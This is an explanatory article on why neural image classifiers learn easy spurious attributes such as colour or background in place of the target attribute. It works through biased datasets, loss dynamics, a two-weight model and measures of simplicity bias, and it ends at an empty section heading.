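# Why neural classifiers learn easy bias attributes instead of the target, and the evidence for simplicity bias

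## Biased training data and how a classifier learns from it

A neural image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, using a rule it learns from labelled examples. The examples often fit more than one rule. For example, in a task of naming handwritten digits, each of the ten digits might have a different usual colour, such as red for zeros and green for ones. In the training images, 99% of the digits appear in their usual colour and 1% in one of the nine other colours. A rule based on shape can get every training image right, while a rule based on colour alone gets 99% of them right. On a test set where every digit appears equally often in every colour, the colour rule is right one time in ten, which is no better than guessing.

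Networks trained on such images learn something between the two rules. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) measured 50.3% accuracy for such a network on the balanced test set, compared with 96.4% for the same kind of network trained on digits whose colours carried no information about the label.

### Aligned and conflicting samples

The *target attribute* is the property that the designer wants the classifier to predict, here the digit. The *bias attribute*, also called a spurious or shortcut feature, is another property, here the colour, that matches the label in most training samples but that the classifier should not use. A sample is *bias-aligned* (or majority-group) if a rule using only the bias attribute classifies it correctly, and *bias-conflicting* (or minority-group) if that rule gets it wrong. The *aligned share*, *r*, is the fraction of training samples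 that are bias-aligned. With *r* = 0.99, a training set of 60,000 digits contains 600 bias-conflicting images, about 60 per digit.

In an *unbiased test set* the target and bias attributes are statistically independent. With ten digits and ten colours in equal numbers, a tenth of such a set is still aligned by coincidence, so

accuracy = 0.1 × (accuracy on aligned images) + 0.9 × (accuracy on conflicting images).

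The colour rule gets all the aligned images right and all the conflicting ones wrong, for an overall accuracy of 10%. The network that Nam and colleagues trained got nearly all the aligned images right and 44.8% of the conflicting ones, for an overall accuracy of 50.3%. It had therefore learned a fair amount about shape, but nearly all its errors were on images whose colour belonged to another digit. When colour was the target and the digit was the bias, accuracy hardly changed, so not every bias does this much damage.

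A second measure, *worst-group accuracy*, suits datasets where one kind of sample is rare. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and bias attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these groups. Average accuracy can stay high even when the classifier fails on a group that makes up 1% of the data.

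### What training does to the weights

A neural network passes the pixel values through a stack of *hidden layers*. Each layer takes the list of numbers *h* from the layer below, forms weighted sums of them using a matrix of weights *W*, and applies a simple nonlinear function ξ to every sum:

$$h^{(l)} = \xi\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)}\right)$$

A common choice for ξ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of the top hidden layer are the network's features, *z*. The *last linear layer* computes a weighted sum of these features for each class, called a *logit*, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. A network can therefore underuse digit shape either because its hidden layers compute no features that depend on shape or because the last layer gives those features too little weight.

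The softmax function converts the logits $f_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. For one sample it is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The loss is 0.01 for $p_y = 0.99$, 0.69 for $p_y = 0.5$, and 4.6 for $p_y = 0.01$. *Gradient descent* trains the classifier by computing the gradient, which lists how the average loss responds to a small change in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The stochastic version, standard in practice, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of samples at each step.

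With two classes a single logit *f* is enough. Write the label *y* as +1 or −1. The *margin* is then *m* = *yf*, which is positive when the classifier is right and larger when it is more confident. (With more classes, the usual margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others. The word also has a geometric sense, the distance from a sample to the boundary between the classes, and a "max-margin" classifier makes the smallest such distance as large as possible.) The loss, and the rate at which it falls as the margin grows, are

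$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = 1-p_y$$

The second quantity sets how much influence a sample has on training. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. At a margin of −5, where the network is confidently wrong, it is 0.99. *Fishr* (2021), a paper on classifiers that must work across several data sources, shows that the gradient for the last-layer weight on feature *k* is the prediction error multiplied by $z_k$, the value of that feature. By the chain rule, the same error multiplies the gradient in every hidden layer. A sample that the network already classifies correctly with confidence therefore contributes almost nothing to the update of any weight, even if the image contains useful information about shape.

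The effect is easy to calculate for 100 coloured digits from a two-class version with *r* = 0.99, where 99 images are aligned and one is conflicting. A classifier with a single weight *w* that uses only colour gives each aligned image margin *w* and the conflicting image margin −*w*. At *w* = 0, every image pulls with strength 0.5, 99 of them upwards and one downwards, so the weight grows. At *w* = log 99, about 4.6, each aligned image pulls with strength only 0.01. Their total pull of 0.99 equals the conflicting image's pull in the opposite direction, so the weight stops growing.

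### The image datasets

Experimenters construct most of the standard datasets artificially, so that they know *r* exactly.

| Dataset | Target attribute | Bias attribute | Aligned share *r* | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, ten classes | digit | colour | 0.95 to 0.995 | 60,000 |
| Coloured MNIST, two classes | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | red or green | 0.80 in one half, 0.90 in the other | 50,000 |
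| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of image damage | 0.95 to 0.995 | 50,000 |
| Dominoes | lower image | upper image | 0.95 to 1 | 50,000 in the original version |
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | land or water background | 0.95 | 4,795 |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 0.55 | 162,770 |

Ten-class Coloured MNIST is built from MNIST, a standard set of grey handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues chose ten colours at random, paired each with a digit and added a little noise to the colour of each image. More noise makes the colour harder to identify. They took the same approach with Corrupted CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and in the corrupted version, images of the same kind usually share one form of damage, such as snow, fog or pixelation. A second version mainly uses types of noise and blur.

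Dominoes images stack one picture on another. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses the original version, in which a handwritten zero sits above a car or a one above a truck. Both halves always match the label, so *r* = 1 and there are no conflicting samples. The training data doesn't indicate which half a classifier should use, and the experimenter chooses to call the lower half the target. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) also uses aligned shares of 0.99 and 0.95, and in some versions replaces the vehicle with another handwritten digit (seven or nine) or a garment (coat or dress).

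To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four numbers but swap the bird types. After ordinary training, a network reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst group, although it had classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly in training. It had fitted the training images from the rare groups without learning enough to classify new ones reliably.

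Waterbirds is a less clean experiment than the coloured digits. *Change is Hard* (2023) lists it as a case of class imbalance as well as spurious correlation. Landbirds make up 77% of the training birds, which favours the answer "landbird" whatever the background. Experimenters also usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the network may have features useful for telling birds apart before training on Waterbirds begins.

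CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains a naturally occurring correlation between gender and hair colour. Its training set has 71,629 women and 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. The share of bias-aligned images is a poor summary of this correlation, because the rule "women are blond, men are not" fits only 55% of the images, while answering "not blond" every time fits 85%. Gender is a strong predictor only for men, 98% of whom are not blond. Even this one-sided correlation is enough to cause low accuracy in one group. Sagawa and colleagues measured 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which reports a nearly identical 40.4%, identifies that group as blond men.

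### Two versions of Coloured MNIST

The two-class and ten-class versions of Coloured MNIST pose different problems, though papers often call both by the same name. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the two-class version. Digits 0 to 4 get label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get label 1, and a random 25% of the labels are then flipped. Each image is coloured red or green according to the resulting label, with exceptions for 20% of images in one half of the training data and 10% in the other. In the test set the exceptions rise to 90%, which reverses the correlation.

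Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that identified every shape correctly would match only 75% of the training labels, while one that used only colour would match 85%. When the two attributes disagree, colour is the better guess, so a learner that weighed both correctly would always follow colour. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, not far from the 10% that colour alone would give there. The excess over 85% in training suggests that the network also memorised some individual images. These results can be explained without a preference for easy attributes, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

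In the ten-class version the labels are clean. Shape fits every training image and colour fits 99% (*r* = 0.99), so shape has the higher predictivity, meaning how reliably an attribute indicates the label in the training data. On new images from the same source, colour is arguably more reliable than the network's imperfect knowledge of shape, since the network that Nam and colleagues used got 96.4% of new digits right even without a colour bias. At *r* = 0.95, colour is less reliable by either standard, yet accuracy on the unbiased test set still dropped to 77.6%. Predictivity is no reason to rank colour above shape in that case. The obvious candidate for the missing factor is *availability*, how easily a network can extract an attribute from the input, apart from its predictivity.

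Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) drew the same distinction in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They built a two-class digit task without label noise and transformed the images so that a straight boundary separated the classes perfectly by shape. They then added a two-valued "background colour" whose correlation with the label reversed completely at test time. The test accuracy of a max-margin linear classifier still fell steadily as the share of training images whose colour aligned with the label rose from 0.5 to 1. The failure therefore requires neither noisy labels nor a target attribute with a complicated boundary. Results on the noisy two-class dataset are weak evidence that networks favour easy attributes, because colour's greater reliability is enough to explain why networks use it there.

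### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to use simple predictive features before, or instead of, complex ones. Researchers first proposed it to explain why networks work so well. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit images with random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks classify new images accurately when trained on real labels. Many functions fit the training data, so researchers needed to explain why networks learn ones that also work on new images. A popular explanation was that networks favour simple functions and that simple functions generalise. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found that the way a network's parameters determine its function is biased towards low-complexity functions. On this view, the preference exists even before training.

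Shah and colleagues objected in 2020 that "simple" had remained vague, and that earlier theory had considered only problems where every predictive feature was simple. The coloured-digit and Dominoes datasets pair a simple feature with a complex one. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, ignoring the complex feature may do no harm and can even prevent overfitting, as *Gradient Starvation* argues. If the simple feature stops matching the label, ignoring the complex one produces errors. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is suboptimal. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues argue that the bias can keep a network relying on a shortcut when data are scarce, but can also stop it from learning complex cues that are just as unreliable.

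The original explanation also has a gap. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer argument is about the simplicity of the single model that training produces, and they know of no theorem linking that to generalisation. The claim that simple models generalise is therefore an assumption about the data, and it is false when a model is trained on digits in their usual colours and tested on digits in any colour.

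## Which biases do harm, and which samples are fitted first

If networks learn colour instead of shape because colour is more available, swapping the two attributes' roles should change the result even if the correlation is equally strong. In 2020, Nam and colleagues tested this at *r* = 0.99 by training one network to name the digit while colour was the bias, and another to name the colour while the digit was the bias. They did the same with objects and types of image damage in two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10. For every task, they also trained a comparison network on data without the correlation. The table gives accuracy on the unbiased test set.

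| Dataset | Target | Bias | Biased training data | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Coloured MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | object | damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | damage | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | object | damage | 21.07% | 79.65% |
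| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | damage | object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

In all three datasets, only one of the two attributes does harm when it is the bias. A colour bias nearly halves accuracy at naming digits, but a digit bias barely changes accuracy at naming colours.

Predictivity cannot explain the asymmetry, because in both tasks the target matches the label in every training image and the bias matches it in 99%. If zeros are usually red, "zero" and "red" describe the same class in the aligned images, so the tasks need differ only in the labels of the 1% of images that conflict. For example, a red seven is grouped with the sevens in one task and with the zeros in the other. Relabelling the 600 conflicting images is enough to move accuracy from 50% to almost 100%.

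Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on the unbiased test set, compared with training on unbiased data, and *benign* if it does not. The label depends on which attribute is the target and which is the bias, so the same correlation can be malignant in one arrangement and benign when the roles are swapped. When the object was the bias, accuracy at identifying the type of image corruption fell by 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Read strictly, the definition would make these cases malignant. The paper treats them as benign, which is reasonable given that accuracy fell by more than 57 points with the roles swapped.

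### How the damage grows with the aligned share

Nam and colleagues repeated the training in the malignant direction with four shares of aligned images in the training set. In each pair of figures below, the first is accuracy on the whole unbiased test set and the second is accuracy on only its conflicting images.

| *r* | Conflicting digits in training | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version |
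|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 77.6% / 75.2% | 45.2% / 39.4% | 41.3% / 35.0% |
| 0.98 | 1,200 | 62.3% / 58.1% | 30.2% / 22.7% | 28.3% / 20.5% |
| 0.99 | 600 | 50.3% / 44.8% | 22.7% / 14.2% | 20.7% / 12.1% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 35.3% / 28.2% | 17.9% / 10.5% | 17.4% / 10.0% |

(The 20.7% at *r* = 0.99 is the same entry as the 21.07% in the swap experiment. The paper prints it both ways.)

Judging from the digit figures, the network gets practically every aligned test image right at all four aligned shares, so practically all the lost accuracy is on conflicting images. Even at the highest share, where only 300 of the 60,000 training images are conflicting, the network still gets 28% of new conflicting images right.

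The object results are worse throughout, and those at *r* = 0.995 are a little odd. From the two figures for each version, accuracy on the aligned images works out to only about 84%, compared with 98% or 99% at *r* = 0.99. If it was still 98% or 99%, accuracy on the conflicting images must have been 8% or 9%, slightly below the printed values.

*SelecMix* (2022), by a different group, reports 44.1% accuracy on conflicting digits at *r* = 0.99 and 59.3% at *r* = 0.98, within about a point of the original results.

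Because the training set always has the same size, raising *r* both strengthens the correlation and removes counterexamples, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects. The task is still possible with few counterexamples, since all 60,000 images show a digit's shape. A debiasing method that Nam and colleagues propose in the same paper reached 74.0% accuracy on the unbiased test set after training on the same data at *r* = 0.99, so ordinary training made poor use of the shape information.

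### The two loss curves

Nam and colleagues also tracked the average training loss separately for aligned and conflicting samples. Under a malignant bias, the aligned loss dropped quickly to almost zero, while the conflicting loss first rose and started to fall only once the aligned loss was close to zero. Under a benign bias, the two losses were nearly the same throughout training. This pattern held in all three datasets.

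The rise in loss on the conflicting images means that the network is doing worse than guessing on them. A network that has learned nothing gives each of ten digits a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. If the conflicting images were only harder to learn, their loss would stay near 2.3 until the network learned them. But the network has learned that red means zero, so it gives a red seven a high probability of being a zero and perhaps a 1% probability of being a seven, for a loss of 4.6.

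The later fall is harder to interpret. The network might be learning what sevens look like, or it might be memorising the few red sevens in the training data, which would not help it classify new ones. It must learn something about shape, since memorised images alone could not produce 44.8% accuracy on new conflicting digits. But there is also evidence of memorisation. *Echoes* (2023) describes biased models whose training error falls in every group as they overfit the conflicting samples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces high training accuracy on minority samples to a small set of neurons critical for memorising them.

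Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked for memorisation in a network that had finished training on Waterbirds. Blurring the training images changed the network's prediction for about 70% of the images in each conflicting minority group (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land), but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar attributes the difference to the network learning one shared rule for the aligned images but fitting each conflicting image individually, which makes its predictions for the conflicting images easier to upset.

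The difference is large, but the test has a confound. The blur removes fine detail but preserves coarse structure and colour, so it probably damages the bird more than the background. A network that recognised the birds in conflicting images by a general rule, using feathers or beaks, would also change its answer once the blur removed them. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one training run. It shows that the network relies on different information to classify the two kinds of image, but not how much of the difference is due to memorisation.

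### The parallel with wrong labels

Nam and colleagues connect their loss curves to earlier work on training data with wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times, each time for one pass through the data from a different random initialisation. With real images, the network classified many of the same examples correctly every time and many others incorrectly every time. With random noise, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. So which samples a network fits first depends largely on the data and only partly on the random starting weights.

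Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then declined as the network fitted the random labels. They concluded that networks learn simple, widely shared patterns before they memorise exceptions.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the images random labels. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to the wrong label. They proved that a linear classifier does the same on two overlapping clouds of points in many dimensions. At the start, every sample has about the same prediction error, so the gradient points in an average direction determined by the correctly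 labelled majority. As the classifier fits the majority, the errors on those samples shrink while the errors on the mislabelled ones grow, until the mislabelled samples dominate the gradient and the classifier memorises them.

A network that has so far learned only colour cannot distinguish a red seven labelled "seven" from a red zero with the wrong label. This explains the pattern of loss on the conflicting samples. However, the conflicting digits share a pattern that the network could learn, whereas random labels follow no pattern and can only be memorised. Late training on conflicting samples can therefore do some good, unlike late training on wrong labels, which does harm.

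### A model with two weights

The argument about averages also applies to biased data, and a classifier with only two weights is enough to show when the conflicting loss will rise. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the bias attribute *a* equal *y* with probability *r* and −*y* otherwise. The classifier receives two numbers and gives each one a weight:

$$x = (b_c\,y,\; b_s\,a), \qquad f(x) = w_c b_c\, y + w_s b_s\, a$$

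The subscript *c* marks the target (or "core") attribute and *s* the spurious one. The constants $b_c$ and $b_s$ set how large each attribute appears in the input, and they stand in for availability. Every aligned sample has the same margin, and so does every conflicting sample:

$$m_{\text{aligned}} = w_c b_c + w_s b_s, \qquad m_{\text{conflicting}} = w_c b_c - w_s b_s$$

Training starts with both weights at zero, where every sample pulls with strength ½. All samples pull the target weight upwards. A share *r* of them pulls the bias weight upwards and a share 1 − *r* pulls it downwards, for a net pull proportional to 2*r* − 1. With a learning rate η, which sets the step size, the first step of gradient descent gives

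$$w_c = \frac{\eta}{2}\, b_c, \qquad w_s = \frac{\eta}{2}\, b_s (2r-1)$$

and putting these weights into the margins gives

$$m_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[b_c^2 + b_s^2(2r-1)\right], \qquad m_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\left[b_c^2 - b_s^2(2r-1)\right]$$

The *b*s appear squared because the size of an attribute counts twice, once in how fast its weight grows and once in how much that weight then adds to the output. The conflicting margin falls below zero, and the conflicting loss rises, exactly when

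$$b_s^2(2r-1) > b_c^2$$

In this example, *r* = 0.95 and $b_c$ = 1. If the bias is twice as large as the target in the input ($b_s$ = 2), the conflicting margin is proportional to 1 − 4 × 0.9 = −2.6 and the aligned margin to 4.6. The first step therefore makes the classifier better on 95% of the samples and worse on the other 5%. If the bias is half as large as the target ($b_s$ = 0.5), the two margins are proportional to 0.775 and 1.225. The classifier then improves on both kinds of sample from the start, and the bias does no harm.

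If the two attributes are equally large, the condition cannot hold for any *r* below 1. In this model, even a very strong correlation does not set the conflicting samples back unless the bias is also easier to use. The bias needs less of an advantage as the correlation gets stronger. The ratio $b_s/b_c$ must exceed 2.24 at *r* = 0.6, 1.05 at *r* = 0.95 and 1.01 at *r* = 0.99.

Continuing the training in very small steps, with $b_s$ = 2 and *r* = 0.95, reproduces the malignant loss curves. Both losses start at 0.69. The conflicting loss rises to about 1.4 and starts to fall when the aligned loss has dropped to about 0.07. Getting the conflicting samples right takes roughly five times as much training as reaching that peak. The model has no hidden layers, involves no memorisation, and has a target that is not hard to represent, so a difference in input size and a majority of aligned samples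 are enough to produce the order that Nam and colleagues observed.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a similar result for very wide networks. Their condition is

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$$

where α is the aligned share, written *r* above. When it holds, there is an initial period in which the loss at the average margin is above log 2 (0.69, the loss of a two-class guess) for conflicting samples and below log 2 for aligned ones. The condition appears to lack the squares, but its β does not measure the size of the input. Fazla and Hashemi use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for wide networks that describes how much a training step on one sample changes the output for another. Their β is the strength of that influence through each attribute. In the two-weight model the influence of one sample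 on another is the product of their inputs, $b_c^2\,yy' + b_s^2\,aa'$, so β equals *b*² and the two conditions are identical.

Fazla and Hashemi overlook this difference in one place. To check the theorem, they trained a linear classifier on artificial data in which β is the size of the input, like *b* above, but they used the condition without squares. With a target of size 1, a bias of size 1.5 and α = 0.75, their formula gives 0.75, which is below 1 and predicts no harm. The correct value is 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125, so the conflicting loss does rise. The mistake affects the boundary in that check but not the theorem.

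The theorem also makes strong assumptions, since it gives each attribute a separate part of the network with its own weights. A second version lets attribute strengths differ between samples. In that version, the loss of a conflicting sample rises only if its own bias attribute is strong enough relative to its target attribute. Fazla and Hashemi also tested a real network, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. While training it on Waterbirds, they regularly showed it pictures of landbirds on land in full, with only the bird, and with only the background. The logits for the background alone settled much sooner than those for the bird alone.

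In all these models, each attribute is simple to use on its own. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a shortcut also dominates when the target is a nonlinear combination of inputs, though only if the share of conflicting samples shrinks towards zero.

### Why the model does not explain lasting neglect

After enough training, the two-weight classifier gets every sample right. Its bias weight never returns to zero. In the long run, as the margins become large, it settles at the value given by

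$$b_s w_s = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

or about 1.47 for *r* = 0.95. With $b_s$ = 2, the product $b_s w_s$ first overshoots to about 2.1 and then sinks back towards that value. No sample ever pulls the target weight down, so that weight grows without limit. The target eventually outweighs the bias by any factor one likes, and the classifier approaches the max-margin solution, which for these data uses the target alone.

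It gets there very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the case $b_c = b_s = 1$ exactly, using the loss $e^{-m}$, which is almost the same as the logistic loss at large margins. After training for a time *t*,

$$w_c = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log(1+2rt) + \log(1+2(1-r)t)\right], \qquad w_s = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log(1+2rt) - \log(1+2(1-r)t)\right]$$

At *r* = 0.95, the bias weight is 24% as large as the target weight at *t* = 1,000 and still 11% as large at *t* = 1,000,000. The gradients shrink as the margins grow, so training reduces the relative size of the bias weight learned in the first steps very slowly.

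To test whether this matters in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues changed the balance of the data without changing its content. They made two copies of each image in a set, one with an aligned bias attribute and one with a conflicting one. Then they duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting copies ten to one. The duplicates contain nothing new and don't change the max-margin solution. Even so, networks trained on the unbalanced set were more easily misled by changes in the bias attribute at test time than networks trained on the balanced set. This happened with handwritten digits in two classes and with CIFAR-10 photographs.

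Slow dilution still doesn't fully explain 44.8% accuracy on conflicting digits. The two-weight model has only four possible inputs, so a classifier that gets the conflicting training samples right also gets every conflicting test sample right. Real networks can fit the conflicting training samples and still misclassify some conflicting test samples, as happened when Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds. The model explains the order of learning, but not why the target stays neglected.

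Nagarajan and colleagues offer one candidate explanation, called a geometric skew. In real data, unlike in the four-point model, a classifier needs larger weights to separate more images, which they confirmed for digits and for photographs. This is probably because a larger set contains more awkward cases. A max-margin classifier is the one that separates the training data with the smallest weights. Separating all the images by shape would require weights of total size $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$. Using colour for the many aligned images, and shape only for the few conflicting ones, requires shape weights of about $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$, which is much smaller, so the max-margin classifier uses colour however long it trains.

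They turned this into bounds on the colour weight. Writing κ for the ratio $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$, with the colour attribute taking the values +1 and −1 and small correction terms left out,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1$$

If κ = 0.04, the colour weight is at least 0.6. Giving an image the opposite colour then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an image whose margin was 1. If κ is close to 1, as it is when conflicting images are about as common as aligned ones, the upper bound forces the colour weight towards zero. For κ above 0.25, the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. For κ below 0.25, the proof shows that more training cannot remove a linear classifier's reliance on the bias, even when the target attribute is perfectly predictive and a straight boundary can separate the classes. The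 proof does not cover deep networks, for which Nagarajan and colleagues rely on experiments and analogy.

### Whether "easier" explains anything

Nam and colleagues conclude from the swap experiment that a bias is malignant when it is easier to learn than the target. This argument risks being circular. They call colour easier than shape because colour does the harm and the network fits it first, but "easier" was supposed to explain those two facts.

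The experiment is still informative, because the definitions allow two attributes to each spoil the learning of the other, and no such pair turned up. The comparison networks, which saw no correlation, provide some independent evidence. They reached 100% accuracy for colour and 96.4% for digits, and at least 99.6% for damage and about 80% for objects. In each dataset, the attribute that networks learn better in isolation is the one that does harm as a bias. However, the experiment tested few pairs, and final accuracy is a crude measure of ease because it does not show how quickly the network learned.

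A stronger test would be to make the same bias easier or harder to learn and check whether the harm changes. Nam and colleagues tried this in an appendix, but the results are unconvincing. When they varied the random noise in the digits' colours over a tenfold range, accuracy on the unbiased test set stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%. Perhaps the ten colours were easy to tell apart at every noise level, which would mean the experiment didn't really vary the ease of the bias. When they increased the severity of the damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 35.4% to 22.7% in the first version and from 32.0% to 20.7% in the second. This fits the hypothesis, since severe damage is presumably easier to detect, but the damage also hides the object and makes the target harder to learn.

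Two of the appendix figures also cannot describe the same networks on the same test images. For the mildest damage in the first version, the paper gives 44.2% accuracy on conflicting images and 35.4% overall. Conflicting images make up nine tenths of the unbiased test set, so 44.2% accuracy on them would by itself make overall accuracy at least 39.8%.

The two-weight model avoids the circularity because $b_c$ and $b_s$ are fixed before training begins, but nobody can determine such constants from a photograph. The explanation needs a measure of ease that does not depend on which attribute the classifier ends up learning. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) audits datasets in a similar way, with one score for how well an attribute predicts the label and another for how well a model can recover the attribute from the input.

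## Measuring how easy an attribute is to learn

Researchers have proposed several measures of ease that avoid this circularity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on what makes a feature "simple" and lists seven competing definitions. Paren conjectures that these definitions agree on most features that weren't designed to make them disagree.

### Linear pieces in the boundary

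Shah and colleagues measure how simple a feature is by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. Their linear feature is a single number *z* that lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive samples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative samples, so the boundary needs only one piece, a threshold at zero. In a *k*-slab feature, the classes alternate in *k* separate bands along *z*, and the boundary needs *k* − 1 pieces. With three slabs, for instance, the positive samples might lie near −1 and 1 and the negative ones near 0, so separating them takes two thresholds.

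Simplicity is measured by the number of pieces needed to reach the best accuracy a feature allows, so a simple feature need not be fully predictive. Shah and colleagues also use a noisy linear feature, in which 10% of the samples fall between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of their label. No classifier using only this feature can exceed 95% accuracy, but reaching that accuracy takes only one piece.

The count does not depend on the size of the signal, so multiplying *z* by 100 leaves it unchanged. But the two-weight model shows that size affects how fast a classifier learns an attribute. There is also no practical way to count the pieces needed to tell photographs of cars from photographs of trucks. In the Dominoes images, Shah and colleagues match the handwritten digit to a linear feature and the vehicle to a slab feature by analogy, without counting pieces.

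### Decodability from an untrained network

A network with random weights preserves some attributes of its input better than others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this by passing images through untrained networks, recording the activations of an upper layer, and training a linear classifier to predict each attribute from them. Their images showed objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. Each attribute had seven classes, so guessing gives 14.3% accuracy.

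Colour was the easiest attribute to decode, followed by shape and then texture, in both AlexNet (an early eight-layer image network) and ResNet-50. The linear classifier predicted colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A likely reason is that colour shifts the activations similarly wherever the object appears, while the effect of shape depends on the object's position and rotation, which varied between images.

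The order of decodability before training also predicted the order after it. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images where two attributes both matched the label perfectly (*r* = 1), colour ended up more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture. In a separate dataset of binary strings, the network favoured a linear feature, which was again more decodable before training, over one that required an exclusive-or (XOR). This is better evidence than the swap experiment because the ranking was measured before training. But three visual attributes give only one ranking to check, and the image experiment measured how decodable each attribute was after training, not how much the network relied on it.

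The accuracy figures depend heavily on the network and layer that produced them. For large letters made up of small letters, a linear classifier identified both the large letter (shape) and the small letter (texture) with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with only about 25% from ResNet-50. The measure also cannot rank two attributes that both reach 100%. The ranking of shape and texture on these images does not hold in general, since networks trained on ImageNet usually rely more on texture than on shape.

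### Amplification and nesting

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, introduced the distinction between predictivity and availability, and split availability into two quantities that an experimenter can set. They start with one number for the shortcut attribute, $z_s$, and one for the core attribute, $z_c$, and spread both across 100 inputs:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

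Each *w* is a random direction of length 1. The factor α is the attribute's *amplification*, which plays the same role as *b* in the two-weight model. It covers redundancy as well as size, because copying a value into four inputs lengthens the signal as much as doubling the value in one input. *Nesting* is the number of random nonlinear layers that an attribute's signal passes through before being added to the input. With no nesting, a weighted sum of the inputs recovers the attribute. Each extra layer adds a transformation that the classifier has to undo.

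In pictures, amplification roughly corresponds to area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours were equally predictive of the class, and ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied more on the larger shape. They also made the background of Waterbirds images less available by removing patches or colour from it, and accuracy rose on images where the background conflicted with the bird. This is a cleaner test than the one in which Nam and colleagues varied the severity of image damage, because it leaves the bird intact.

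Experimenters set amplification and nesting rather than measure them, so the two apply directly only to data that an experimenter has built. Their definitions also provide no way to convert one into the other, for example to determine whether tenfold amplification makes up for one layer of nesting.

### Degree of a Boolean function

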